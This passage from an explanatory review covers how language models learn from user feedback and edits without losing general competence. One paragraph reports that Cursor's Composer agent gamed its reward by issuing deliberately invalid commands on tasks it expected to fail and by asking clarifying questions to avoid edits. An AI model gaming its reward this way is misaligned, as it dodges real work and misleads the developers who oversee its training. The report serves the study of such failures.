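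These simulated users were also unusually good teachers. They were instructed to react briefly and only to the features in their profile, so nearly every reply was about the preference that the model had to learn. The judge was instructed to ignore factual errors. Because the same model played both the user and the judge, the win rates partly measure how well the trained model learned another model's interpretation of a phrase like "beginner-friendly".

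Real users often change the subject. Kleine Buening and colleagues looked at a handful of examples of this. In one, a user asks for an email and then writes "What is 27*4?" The second message barely changed the probabilities of the words in the email, so the model would have learned almost nothing from it, which is the right outcome. But occasionally an unrelated message produced slightly positive scores, so a user who gives up on a bad answer and moves on could count as mildly satisfied.

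One reply may also reveal too little about the user for the model to generalise from it. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) describes a version that keeps a set of hypotheses about the user's preferences. The model's input includes these hypotheses both when it answers normally and when it also has the user's next message. The model can then learn to apply a preference already in its input, instead of predicting what the next message will ask for.

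### What real replies ask for

A single message can contain a correction, a preference and a new request. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model should learn different things from each. The method splits a reply into parts and compares each part with the original task. A part that every good answer would have satisfied, such as the correction of a factual error, is a required fix. A part that only some good answers would satisfy, such as a request to explain an idea with a kitchen analogy, is an optional refinement. Anything else, such as a sudden request for a poem, teaches the model nothing about its earlier answer.

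The method trains one adapter on the required fixes, using a form of self-distillation with an added KL penalty. A second adapter reads the task and the first adapter's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a refinement. When Li and colleagues removed the examples of answers to leave alone from one model's training, its instruction-following score fell from 69.7 to 57.6.

They also used MemoryBench, which has simulated feedback, to compare their method with self-distillation on whole replies. Self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's average score only from 49.2 to 49.6 and lowered Ministral3-14B's from 49.8 to 48.7. Learning only the required fixes raised the scores to 51.9 and 51.4, and adding the second adapter raised them to 55.9 and 53.2. So the benefits of learning from whole replies depend heavily on the tasks and the model.

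Li and colleagues also compared how useful simulated and real feedback are. They counted a reply as fully usable if it was relevant to the answer, identified a problem, was specific and could be acted on. Simulated feedback was fully usable on 97.0% of MemoryBench tasks, compared with 50.4% in logs from real users. Matching the two sets by task type hardly changed the difference. Real people will therefore probably teach a model more slowly than the simulated users who needed only 50 interactions.

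### Deciding which attempts to learn from

Another common way for a model to learn during use is to keep its successful attempts and train on them. Something has to judge which attempts succeeded, and a wrong judgment trains the model to repeat a failure. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied how such mistakes add up over 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year.

In most of the lives, a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights worked as a shopping assistant in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day it handled 30 requests, and a simulated user reacted to each result. Each night, the program trained a LoRA adapter on the attempts a judge had accepted and replayed recent lessons. In regular exams on 50 other requests, the assistant received a score from 0 to 100 for how well its purchases matched the requests.

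The first experiment changed only the judge, with five lives for each one. The table shows the average exam scores after 14 days.

| Judge | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model's own judgment | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgment, with the user's words | 23.1 |
| No learning | 14.2 |

The self-judging models improved quickly in the first week and then lost most of what they had gained. In five year-long runs, models that judged themselves using the user's words peaked at an average of 52 around day six, fell to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. One model that learned from true outcomes for a year finished at 61. Self-judging models declined with all four adapter designs Kongsilp tried, including some meant to protect old learning.

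These scores mostly measure whether the model buys anything at all. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it bought something in 99% of them, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. A collapsed model had stopped buying. Bad lessons could do so much harm because, if the judge accepted an attempt in which the model had searched but bought nothing, the model practised doing the same.

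### When politeness looks like approval

As an alternative to self-judging, Kongsilp used a separate small model that took only the request and the user's reaction as input. This model stayed fixed during a life, so the assistant's training could not influence it. The first version was trained on satisfaction labels on real chats and worked fairly well with a simulated user who reacted plainly. Kongsilp then made the simulated shopping user more lifelike, so that it answered vaguely and gave up politely, and trained a second version of the small model on labels from a larger model.

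Three of the five lives with this second reader collapsed after the first night. In one, the assistant failed to buy a pair of loafers, and the user left after writing "thank you so much for trying to help me". The reader gave this the highest possible score, so the assistant learned from the failed attempt as if it had succeeded. The other two lives ended close to those that had learned from true outcomes.

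The third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and scored it only if it was. On recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. But it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%, so the stricter check also discards more good lessons.

A small error rate is more dangerous when the assistant usually fails. Let s be the assistant's success rate, g the share of successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts. The share of failures among the lessons is then

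(1 − s) f / [ s g + (1 − s) f ]

Suppose that the judge accepts 40% of successes. With invented values for the other two rates, the share of failures among the lessons is:

| Assistant's success rate | Judge accepts 5% of failures | Judge accepts 1% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 2% |
| 15% | 41% | 12% |
| 5% | 70% | 32% |

A judge that is safe for a competent assistant can therefore be unsafe for a beginner. Bad lessons also lower the assistant's success rate, which makes a larger share of its next lessons bad.

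Kongsilp's results fit this pattern. Across 97 WebShop lives, those with a larger share of failures among the lessons of the first 14 days tended to score lower on the final exam (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, as Kongsilp points out, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures. The correlation also comes mostly from differences between judges. Among the self-judging lives, the share of failures was only weakly related to the outcome.

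The first night gives better evidence of cause and effect because all the lives started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used one of the separate readers, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other thirteen, twelve ended at 28 or above, and one, which never accepted any lesson, ended at 6.

Keeping failures out of the lessons did not prevent long-term decline. With the third reader, one life collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up, and the other four scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. Only 2 to 10% of the lessons in those four lives were failures, yet their scores fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. These four received about two lessons a day, while the models that learned from true outcomes received about 20 and didn't decline. Too few lessons may be the cause, but some lives in an earlier experiment had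 even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day would test this explanation, but Kongsilp has not yet run that experiment.

The study has other limitations. Kongsilp wrote the shopping user, and he built the third reader after seeing how the second one had misread that user's replies. The third reader's labelling guide includes an example almost identical to the loafers reply. The models that learned from true outcomes did not get the second attempts and preference training that the other models got, so the difference between them may not be due entirely to the judge. A larger model might also judge its own work better than one with 0.6 billion weights.

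### When the user cannot see the result

The WebShop user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the assistant changes flight bookings and shop orders in a database that the customer cannot see. Gemini 3 Flash played the customer. The third reader generally interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but in 80% of the conversations it accepted, the customer had thanked the assistant for a task it had failed. One customer asked to cancel all their flights and left satisfied, although the assistant had not completed the task.

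Over 30 days, assistants with 1.7 billion weights learned from these reactions, and the share of exam tasks they completed fell from 23% to 4%. Interpreting the customers' words better would not have helped, because the customers were sincere and didn't know about the mistakes. The nurse's patient is often in the same position. They can say whether the nurse brought the bottle they meant, but may not know whether the dose inside is correct.

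Learning from true outcomes was not safe here either. Assistants of the same size that learned only from real successes fell from 23% to 13% overall. About three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, where they already succeeded most often. Their scores rose on those tasks but fell on shop orders and on phone problems, which they never practised. Learning only from successes may have narrowed their skills. This result is only suggestive, because there were just three lives per condition, the exams were small, and there were no comparison lives without training.

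### Learning from edits

When an assistant drafts an email or a report, the user may edit the draft directly. An edit is more informative than most replies because it shows the wording the user settled on. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that one edit provides three training signals. The edited text is an example to imitate. It also forms a preference pair with the draft, which the user liked less. The number of changes measures how much work the draft left for the user.

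Which signal works best depends on how thoroughly people edit. Someone in a hurry may fix the greeting but leave a clumsy second paragraph, and a model that imitates the edited text learns that paragraph too. Misra and colleagues show that if every edit has at least a probability γ of producing the ideal text, the distribution of edited texts is at most 1 − γ times as far from the ideal as the distribution of drafts. A thorough editor with γ = 0.9 leaves at most a tenth of the gap, while a hasty one with γ = 0.2 may leave four fifths. A preference pair depends less on thorough editing, because it requires only that the edit improved the draft.

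The researchers tested imitation and preference training with simulated users who corrected either everything they disliked in a draft or only part of it. On summaries, the untrained model's drafts needed edits equal to about 0.95 of their length. Imitation reduced this to 0.54 when the training edits were thorough, but only to 0.93 when they were partial. Preference training gave 1.08 with thorough edits, which was worse than no training, and 0.83 with partial ones. Combining the two gave 0.21 and 0.36, respectively. On emails, however, preference training alone did about as well as the combination when the training edits were thorough and much better when they were partial.

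Each of these models trained on 10,000 or 20,000 edits, far more than one person would make in a reasonable time. Misra and colleagues also tested a method that needs far fewer edits from a new user. The developer trains several versions of the model in advance, then tracks how much the user edits each version's drafts and increasingly uses the version whose drafts need the least editing. This method can begin to adapt within a few dozen drafts, but only if one of the existing versions already suits the user.

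An edit may also add something the model couldn't have known, as when a doctor correcting an AI-written note remembers a conversation that nobody recorded. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 patient encounters from a commercial note-writing product and estimated that more than 45% of the notes doctors had edited contained at least one addition or change that the model's input did not support. A model trained on such edits can learn that good notes contain details of this kind and, because it can't learn the missing facts, start to invent them.

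The researchers couldn't publish the doctors' edits, so they tested this on simulated ones. GPT-5.5 revised AI-written hospital summaries to match summaries that doctors had written for the same patients. Training on all of these edits made three models' summaries more like the doctors' but less faithful to the records. On a five-point scale of accuracy, one model fell from 3.39 to 1.94. When the researchers removed the edits that the records did not support before training, the models kept much of the improvement and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners also compared summaries from a trained and an untrained model for ten patients. When the trained model had learned from all the edits, they judged the untrained model's summaries more faithful in eight cases. When it had learned from only the filtered edits, they judged the trained model as good or better in nine.

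Jeong and colleagues also tried removing edits that reflected one doctor's personal style, because they wanted a better model for everyone. A model adapted to one partner would need to keep those edits, but they are difficult to separate from general improvements. GPT-5.5 agreed with experts on only 13 of 25 edits, about what chance would produce, and the experts were unanimous on only 16.

### Learning while people use the product

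Cursor's developers have trained the coding tool's models on the reactions of real users. They started with Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. Tab records whether people accept its suggestions, and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Part of that increase could come from withholding doubtful suggestions, which may be what programmers want.

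*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model to act in ways that earn higher rewards. As often as every five hours, it turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights and tests the new version for losses in ability before releasing it. A live comparison among people doing their own work found modest gains. Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

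Composer also learned to exploit mistakes in the reward. The developers had originally discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided the penalty. It also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are often the right response to an unclear request, but a reward based on users' reactions can easily turn them into a way of avoiding work. The developers changed the reward after noticing that the agent was making fewer and fewer edits.

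Composer is one model for all of Cursor's users. Jackson and colleagues write that the reward is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. Each update uses billions of tokens, more than any individual could supply.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, try to do the same with far less data, for a personal agent that works on the user's computer. A second model reads each reply and rates the agent's previous response as good, bad or neutral. If the reply contains a correction, the second model also condenses it into a short hint, which the agent learns from by self-distillation. The researchers found that a hint sometimes changed a token's probability so much that training became unstable, so they limited the size of each token's score. With the limit they used for personal agents, the comma in the YES/NO example would count as −1 instead of −2.30.

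They tested the system with three simulated users who worked on school maths problems. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows the average number of sessions before the agent's first response satisfied the user three times in a row. Mem0 and Cognee are memory systems that leave the weights unchanged.

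| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Learning from hints alone was slow, at least partly because many replies contain no correction. When all three users trained the same model, combining hints with scores was fastest, perhaps because the users' preferences overlapped. But when each model learned from only one user, changing the weights took almost the same number of sessions as storing notes, though the trained model then has less text to process with each request.

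## How can the model keep its general competence, and how is a loss detected?

A model that has learned to write the way one teacher likes may also have become worse at arithmetic, and the teacher may not notice for weeks. Most ways of preventing this balance two quantities. Write θ for the weights during adaptation and Θ for those of the shared model. Training then minimises

L(θ) = L_partner(θ) + λ · C(θ, Θ)

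The partner loss, L_partner, is low when the model fits what the partner has said and done. The penalty C measures how much the model has changed and is zero if it hasn't. The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily that change is penalized.

### Choosing λ

Take a model with a single weight, which is 0 in the shared model and would be 1 if it fitted the partner perfectly. If the loss is (θ − 1)² + λθ², the best value is

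θ = 1 / (1 + λ)

The weight moves to 0.91 with λ = 0.1, to 0.5 with λ = 1, and to 0.09 with λ = 10. As λ approaches zero, the model fits only the partner's data, including any slips of the tongue, and as λ grows large, it stops learning from that data at all.

The penalty stands in for the prior, so it should count for less as evidence from the partner builds up. If the partner loss is an average over n exchanges, Bayes' rule implies that λ should shrink in proportion to 1/n. With λ = 1 after the first exchange, the partner loss would have 0.5 of the total weight at that point and 0.9 after nine exchanges. Nine consistent uses of "back meds" would count no more than one if λ stayed fixed.

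In real networks, a very large λ freezes only the behaviour that C measures, and a small λ doesn't always cause forgetting, because the amount of training also matters. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained a model with 1.7 billion weights to classify the stance of a text, with no penalty. At the lowest of five learning rates, its accuracy on the new task rose by 12.0 points, and it kept 97.0% of its previously correct answers on four unrelated tasks. At a rate a hundred times higher, its accuracy on the new task fell by 2.1 points, and it kept only 32.9% of those answers. A badly tuned update can therefore harm performance on both new and old tasks, and a developer should fix the tuning before looking for the best λ.

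### Penalties on behaviour and on weights

Developers have five main ways to limit the damage, and they can combine them.

| Protection | How it works | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on changed behaviour | Keeps output probabilities near the shared model's | Running the shared model for comparison | Covers only the inputs compared |
| Penalty on important weights | Holds back weights that earlier tasks depend on | An old value and an importance score for every weight | Small changes in weights can still change behaviour a lot |
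| Replay | Mixes old examples with new ones | Storing or generating examples, and more training | Protects unrehearsed abilities only indirectly |
| Separate adapter | Leaves the shared weights alone | A small file for each person | Competence can fall while the adapter is on |
| Learning from the model's own outputs | Trains on answers the model already tends to give | Generating answers during training | Needs a capable model and a good signal |

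The 2020 listener's KL penalty, which belongs to the first row, cut the loss on unseen pictures from 10% to 2%. KL penalties have been less dependable in language models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) trained four models on 5,000 invented news stories that contradicted what the models knew. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

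| | New facts | Following instructions | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| With a KL penalty | 40.1 | 69.8 | 27.6 | 75.0 |
| With a LoRA adapter | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| Context distillation | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

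The penalty helped a little. It removed most of the loss in a smaller Qwen model, but Llama 3.1 8B followed instructions worse with the penalty than without it (64.9 against 68.1). The researchers tried only one penalty strength, so a different λ might have worked better. Lowering the learning rate protected Qwen2.5-7B much better than the penalty did, but the model scored about five points lower on the new facts.

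Scores on tests of broad knowledge and general reasoning mostly changed little, while scores for instruction-following, maths and code fell. The models had gained these latter skills after pretraining, when developers turned them into assistants. Skills that had improved more at that stage tended to decline more in fine-tuning, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.98 in three of the four models and 0.56 in the fourth. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning pushes a model back towards its pretrained state.

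Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalises changes to the weights themselves. It uses

C(θ, Θ) = Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − Θᵢ)²

where Fᵢ estimates how strongly the model's outputs on earlier tasks depend on weight i. Suppose two weights would each move from 0 to 1 to fit the partner, with importance scores of 9 and 0.1. With λ = 1, the important weight moves only to 0.1 and the other to 0.91. The partner's habits therefore go mostly into weights that earlier tasks hardly use.

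For small changes, this sum is roughly proportional to the KL divergence, so it can approximate the behavioural penalty with little computation. For larger changes, the approximation fails. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared predictors of forgetting in a small image classifier. Importance-weighted change in the weights accounted for 58% of the variation in forgetting, and KL divergence for 96%. Some models forgot a lot although their weights had barely changed.

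### Replay that the model writes itself

Replay needs examples from the model's earlier training, but someone who adapts a downloaded model rarely has that data. Cho and colleagues instead use a frozen copy of the model to write questions and answers for a short list of old tasks, such as school maths and general knowledge. The model being adapted then trains on these alongside the new material. The researchers also tested four unlisted tasks to see whether the method preserved those too.

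Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the new task, again stance classification, rose by about 28 points in every version.

| Material added to the new examples | Change on the four unlisted tasks |
|---|---|
| None | −4.34 points |
| Replay of one old task | −3.99 points |
| Real examples from four old tasks | +0.86 points |
| Self-written examples for the same four tasks | +1.07 points |

The self-written examples protected the model as well as the real ones, and the range of tasks mattered far more than who wrote the examples. In a separate experiment with medical questions, replaying a list of four tasks preserved more correct answers than replaying either half of the list, at all three model sizes. When the 4B model chose two tasks from the list to replay after seeing information about the new task, it kept 95.7% of its correct answers on the unlisted tasks, compared with 92.9% when the two tasks were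 chosen at random. Choosing did not help the 0.6B and 1.7B models.

If the total amount of training is fixed, replay takes the place of new examples. When Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 medical examples with replay, the worst loss on an unlisted task shrank from 1.56 points to 0.68, but the gain on medical questions also fell, from 1.17 to 0.49. Because one person supplies so few examples, a developer would want to keep them all and add replay, even though this requires more training.

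Self-written replay also reinforces the frozen copy's mistakes and style. If the shared model tends to give long, formal answers and the partner wants short ones, the replayed examples work against training it to be brief.

### A separate adapter for each person

A LoRA adapter turns a table of weights W into W + BA, where B and A are the two thin tables described earlier. At rank 8, meaning a width of eight, the adapter for a table of 4,096 by 4,096 contains

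2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536

weights. W has 16,777,216, so the adapter adds about 0.4%. A model with 200 such tables would need about 13 million extra weights per person, or 26 megabytes at two bytes each.

The great advantage of an adapter is that it can be removed. Removing its update, BA, restores the shared model exactly, and the update never affects other users. A developer who changes the shared weights directly can restore them only by keeping a copy of the originals.

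But the person is using W + BA, and a low rank does not keep BA small. In the table above, Qwen2.5-7B with an adapter lost 4.8 points on instructions and 6.3 on maths. When Padmanabhan and colleagues used biomedical articles instead of news stories, the losses were 6.2 and 11.3 points. Adapters usually learned fewer of the new facts, so part of their protection comes from learning less. Software could switch the adapter off for requests unrelated to the partner's habits, but it would have to recognise those requests.

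### Learning from the model's own outputs

Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it has just written, and off-policy when it learns from text written by people, other models or an older version of itself. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, because the model writes an answer and training then makes that answer more or less likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a 3B Qwen model on maths, chemistry and tool use, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of given answers. Both methods could improve the new skill, but imitation lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged even without a KL penalty.

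Their explanation starts from the fact that a task usually has many good solutions. In their small experiment, a network sees a handwritten digit and only has to name a digit that is also even, or also odd. For a picture of a 4, the answer "8" is therefore as good as "4". Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| | "4" | "8" | Odd digits | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
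| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Trained on its own correct answers | 0.735 | 0.245 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Trained on labels that always use "8" | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 2.60 |

Both trained models are right 98% of the time, but training the second meant replacing behaviour that already worked. *RL's Razor* argues that forgetting depends on how far the trained model diverges from the original on the new task, whichever training method was used. In the digit experiment, a curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting on a second task, recognising clothes. In the language models, it accounted for 71%.

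In the most convincing test, which went beyond correlation, the researchers calculated which correct labels would change the digit network least and trained it to imitate those. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. In another comparison, training only on the model's own correct answers protected old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning, which also learns from wrong answers.

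*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) makes the argument about divergence exact. Suppose the starting model is right with probability z and training raises this to α. The total divergence is then the sum of a part that depends only on z and α, and an extra part that comes from any shift in probability among the right answers or among the wrong ones. In the example, the first part is 0.30 and the extra part is 2.30. The extra part is unnecessary for learning an ordinary skill, but it may be the purpose of personalisation, because a partner who wants "8" is asking the model to change which good answer it gives. Adapting to someone's taste therefore requires a minimum amount of divergence, even with on-policy training.

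Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, which a personal assistant rarely has. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score with an expert's answer. The method is similar to the self-distillation from user replies described earlier, but the model acting as the teacher is given the expert's answer instead of a complaint. The training is on-policy because the model learns from answers it has just written without access to the expert's answer.

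On a tool-use test, the model solved 42% of problems alone and all of them when shown an expert's solution to each. As a teacher, it diverged from the starting model by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained to imitate the experts directly. A 7B model then learned three skills in sequence and kept the earlier ones, while the imitating model lost each skill as it started on the next.

The method used about 2.5 times as much computation as imitation and took four times as long. It depends on how well the model learns from an example in its input. Compared with imitation, a 3B model did worse, a 7B model did four points better, and a 14B model did seven points better. The method did not fully prevent the loss of earlier abilities.

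### Does forgetting really follow the KL divergence?

Independent work has also found a benefit from on-policy training. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. When Llama 3.1 8B learned to answer general-knowledge questions by imitating a larger model, its accuracy on other tasks fell by 38.5 points. With reinforcement learning, that accuracy didn't fall, and the model improved more on the new task. Removing the KL penalty from the reinforcement learning made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

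One result from Chen and colleagues is hard to explain with the simple version of the theory. They had the starting model answer the training questions, then trained on the correct answers. According to a proof in *RL's Razor*, these answers come from the distribution closest to the starting model among those that give only correct answers. Yet the models forgot a great deal, probably because repeated training on a limited, fixed set of texts moved them well past that distribution. Forgetting was mild or absent when the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. For a personal assistant, this means that last month's conversations are no longer on-policy data, even though the assistant wrote its side of them.

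Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that the link between divergence and forgetting didn't always hold. They tested it in two models, with two sets of documents and two measures of forgetting. The eight correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. Three were negative, meaning that the models that had diverged further tended to forget less. Each correlation is imprecise because it rests on only a few trained models, but a strong general link should have produced more consistently positive correlations.

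Their own method, the last row in the table of news-story results, shows that on-policy text isn't always necessary either. A frozen copy of the model reads the beginning of a document and predicts the next sentence, and the learner is trained to match those predictions without having read the beginning. The learner therefore trains on the document's own sentences but imitates the frozen copy's probabilities. This taught Qwen2.5-7B more facts than plain fine-tuning, with far less damage.

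Theory gives on-policy training some conditional support. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) studies a simplified model whose behaviour has an old cluster and a new one. It proves that if the training target already includes the old cluster, the best solution under an objective like reinforcement learning's keeps that cluster at its proper share. But in a simulation by Chen and colleagues where the learner could represent only one cluster at a time, this kind of objective caused slightly more forgetting than imitation did.

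The evidence for training on fresh outputs is good, at least for models of this size. The divergence is better used as a warning that a model may have lost competence than as a measure of how much it has lost.

### How to measure a loss

A developer needs four kinds of test, because an update can pass any one of them and still do harm.

| Test | Material | What a bad result indicates |
|---|---|---|
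| The partner | New requests from the same person, kept out of training | The update didn't achieve its purpose |
| Earlier material | Names and preferences the person taught before | New lessons have overwritten old ones |
| General benchmarks | Instructions, maths, code, knowledge and safety | General competence has fallen |
| Reference set | Fixed prompts, never used for training or for choosing replay | Behaviour has moved somewhere the other tests may miss |

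The developer runs all four before and after each update and keeps the previous version in case the new one is worse. The developer also needs to compare each version with the original shared model, because fifty updates that each lower the score by 0.2 points add up to a ten-point loss, even though no single drop would look alarming.

The reference set doesn't need correct answers, because software compares the current model with the shared model. For each prompt, it computes the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, then averages the results over the set. If the current model is the shared model plus an adapter, a second copy isn't needed, because switching the adapter off gives the shared model's probabilities.

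Average scores can hide a loss. In one of Cho and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on four unrelated tasks rose by 0.05 points because 3.61% of the answers went from wrong to right while 3.56% went from right to wrong. For a user who relied on the lost answers, the new ones would not make up for them, so the developer should also record the share of previously correct answers that the model still gets right.

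Comparing individual answers before and after an update also reduces the uncertainty in the measured change in score. Suppose a test has 512 questions and the model gets about 60% right. If the developer treats the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of their difference is about 3.1 points. If 7.2% of the answers changed, with roughly as many going from right to wrong as from wrong to right, the standard error from matched answers is √(0.072/512), or about 1.2 points. These figures cover only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Training runs also vary by chance, and the developer can estimate that variation by repeating the update with different random seeds.

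### What the tests show in personalised models

*COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) ran general tests on a model after a long series of personal updates. The system gives each user a short sequence of learned vectors, equivalent to ten extra tokens in front of every request. For the main model, Qwen3-1.7B, this is only about 20,000 numbers per person. But the system also updates the model's own weights, which all users share, with a small KL penalty for diverging from the original model, so removing one person's vectors doesn't restore it.

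The 256 users were simulated and gave feedback on only some answers. For the rest, the model learned to predict the score the user would have given. After 51 interactions per user, with an update after each, answers to new requests scored 4.69 out of 10 when users gave feedback half the time, up from 2.36. The general scores hardly changed:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 60.12 ± 0.40 | 59.93 ± 0.40 |
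| GSM8K (school maths) | 68.69 ± 1.28 | 69.37 ± 1.27 |
| IFEval (instructions, strictest measure) | 61.74 ± 2.09 | 62.66 ± 2.08 |

This is encouraging, especially because the tests include maths and instruction-following, which Padmanabhan and colleagues found fragile. But if we treat the two MMLU scores as independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of about 1.3 points to a gain of about 0.9. The experiment also doesn't show which protection worked, since Cao and colleagues combined a KL penalty, on-policy training and a low learning rate. Each update also drew on all 256 users, and such varied data may degrade a model less than one person's requests would.

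Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) report less reassuring results in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*. They trained three models of about a billion weights on three tasks in turn, carrying one rank-8 adapter over from task to task. The tasks, which stood in for a user's changing needs, were classifying central-bank statements, answering science questions and doing arithmetic. The table gives average accuracy on all three tasks after each stage, followed by the KL divergence on the reference set.

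| Model | After central-bank task | After science | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 52.2%, 3.0 | 43.8%, 3.7 | 32.0%, 8.0 |
| Qwen | 52.4%, 0.5 | 61.0%, 0.4 | 59.1%, 3.3 |
| Llama | 53.7%, 0.5 | 57.8%, 0.7 | 48.5%, 3.8 |

After the first stage, the three models had almost the same accuracy, and Gemma had improved the most on the task it was learning. Gemma stood out only on the reference set, where its divergence was about six times that of the other two models. In the next stage, its science score rose slightly while its central-bank score fell by 23.7 points. A developer who checked only the current task would have approved both updates.

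The arithmetic stage made all three models worse at arithmetic. The training answers contained only the final number, so the models may have learned to skip the working. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained a reasoning model on medical answers without explanations. Its responses became 29% shorter and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, whereas self-distillation on the same data raised accuracy to 43.7%. People's edits and corrections seldom include reasoning either, so an assistant trained to imitate them faces the same risk.

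However, divergence on the reference set did not reliably indicate a loss of competence. Qwen ended with a divergence of 3.3, higher than Gemma's after the first stage, yet its average accuracy was still far above its initial 38%. Across all the stages, higher divergence went with lower accuracy when the tasks came in this order (correlation −0.85), but only weakly when Paula and colleagues reversed it (−0.29). Their measure also covers only the first token of each answer, so a model that has learned to reply with a bare letter or number can show a large divergence when mostly its format has changed. A high divergence is therefore a reason to look at the model's answers before deciding whether to undo the update.

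### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, and results at one size don't always hold at another. Self-distillation was worse than imitation at 3B and better at 7B, and choosing what to replay helped only at 4B. Larger models may well forget less, because they have more room to store new lessons without disturbing old ones. But they also have more abilities to lose, such as working for hours on a programming project or judging when to refuse a dangerous request, and a decline in either might not lower their scores on a multiple-choice test.

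The tests are also short. MMLU fell by 0.19 points in the *COPE* experiment, but 51 interactions are too few to tell whether the drop was real or equally may have been noise. If it were real and continued at the same rate, an assistant used ten times a day would lose almost 14 points in a year. Losses also don't have to build up steadily. Some of Kongsilp's simulated shop assistants improved for about a week and then collapsed, so they would have looked successful in a five-day trial.

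## What if the partner changes?

An assistant should forget some of what it has learned, though developers who test for forgetting usually count every lost lesson as a failure. If the doctor replaces the Flexeril with another medicine, "back meds" means the new bottle, and an assistant that still uses the old meaning will bring the wrong one. Such changes in what a person wants, or in how they express it, are called preference drift.

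Giving every past exchange equal weight makes the problem worse the longer the partnership lasts. After 200 requests for the old medicine and ten for the new one, the new meaning makes up less than 5% of the record. The system could instead count each exchange 90% as much as the one after it. The record then never weighs more than ten fresh exchanges, and the new meaning has more than half the weight after seven requests. But an allergy that the patient mentioned once, a year ago, loses weight just as quickly.

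Reacting to every surprise is also wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the patient's meaning has changed for good, and that 5% of requests are odd for some passing reason. After one request that fits only the new meaning, a passing reason is about five times as likely as a lasting change. After a second in a row, a lasting change is four times as likely, and after a third, about 80 times. These odds hold only if each odd request has its own cause, and a week of flu could produce a dozen odd requests without any lasting change.

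### Choosing which examples to learn from

Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, try to update a model only on the examples that show drift. Each user has a LoRA adapter. When a new batch of the user's writing arrives, the program gives each text a drift score and trains the adapter on the top 30%. The score is

S = ln(p_base / p_adapted) + α ln p_base

p_base is the typical probability per token that the shared model gives to what the person wrote, and p_adapted is the same probability with the person's current adapter switched on. The first term measures novelty and is high when the adapter predicts the text worse than the shared model does. The second measures quality, assuming that the shared model gives gibberish a low probability. Kim and Kim set α to 1.

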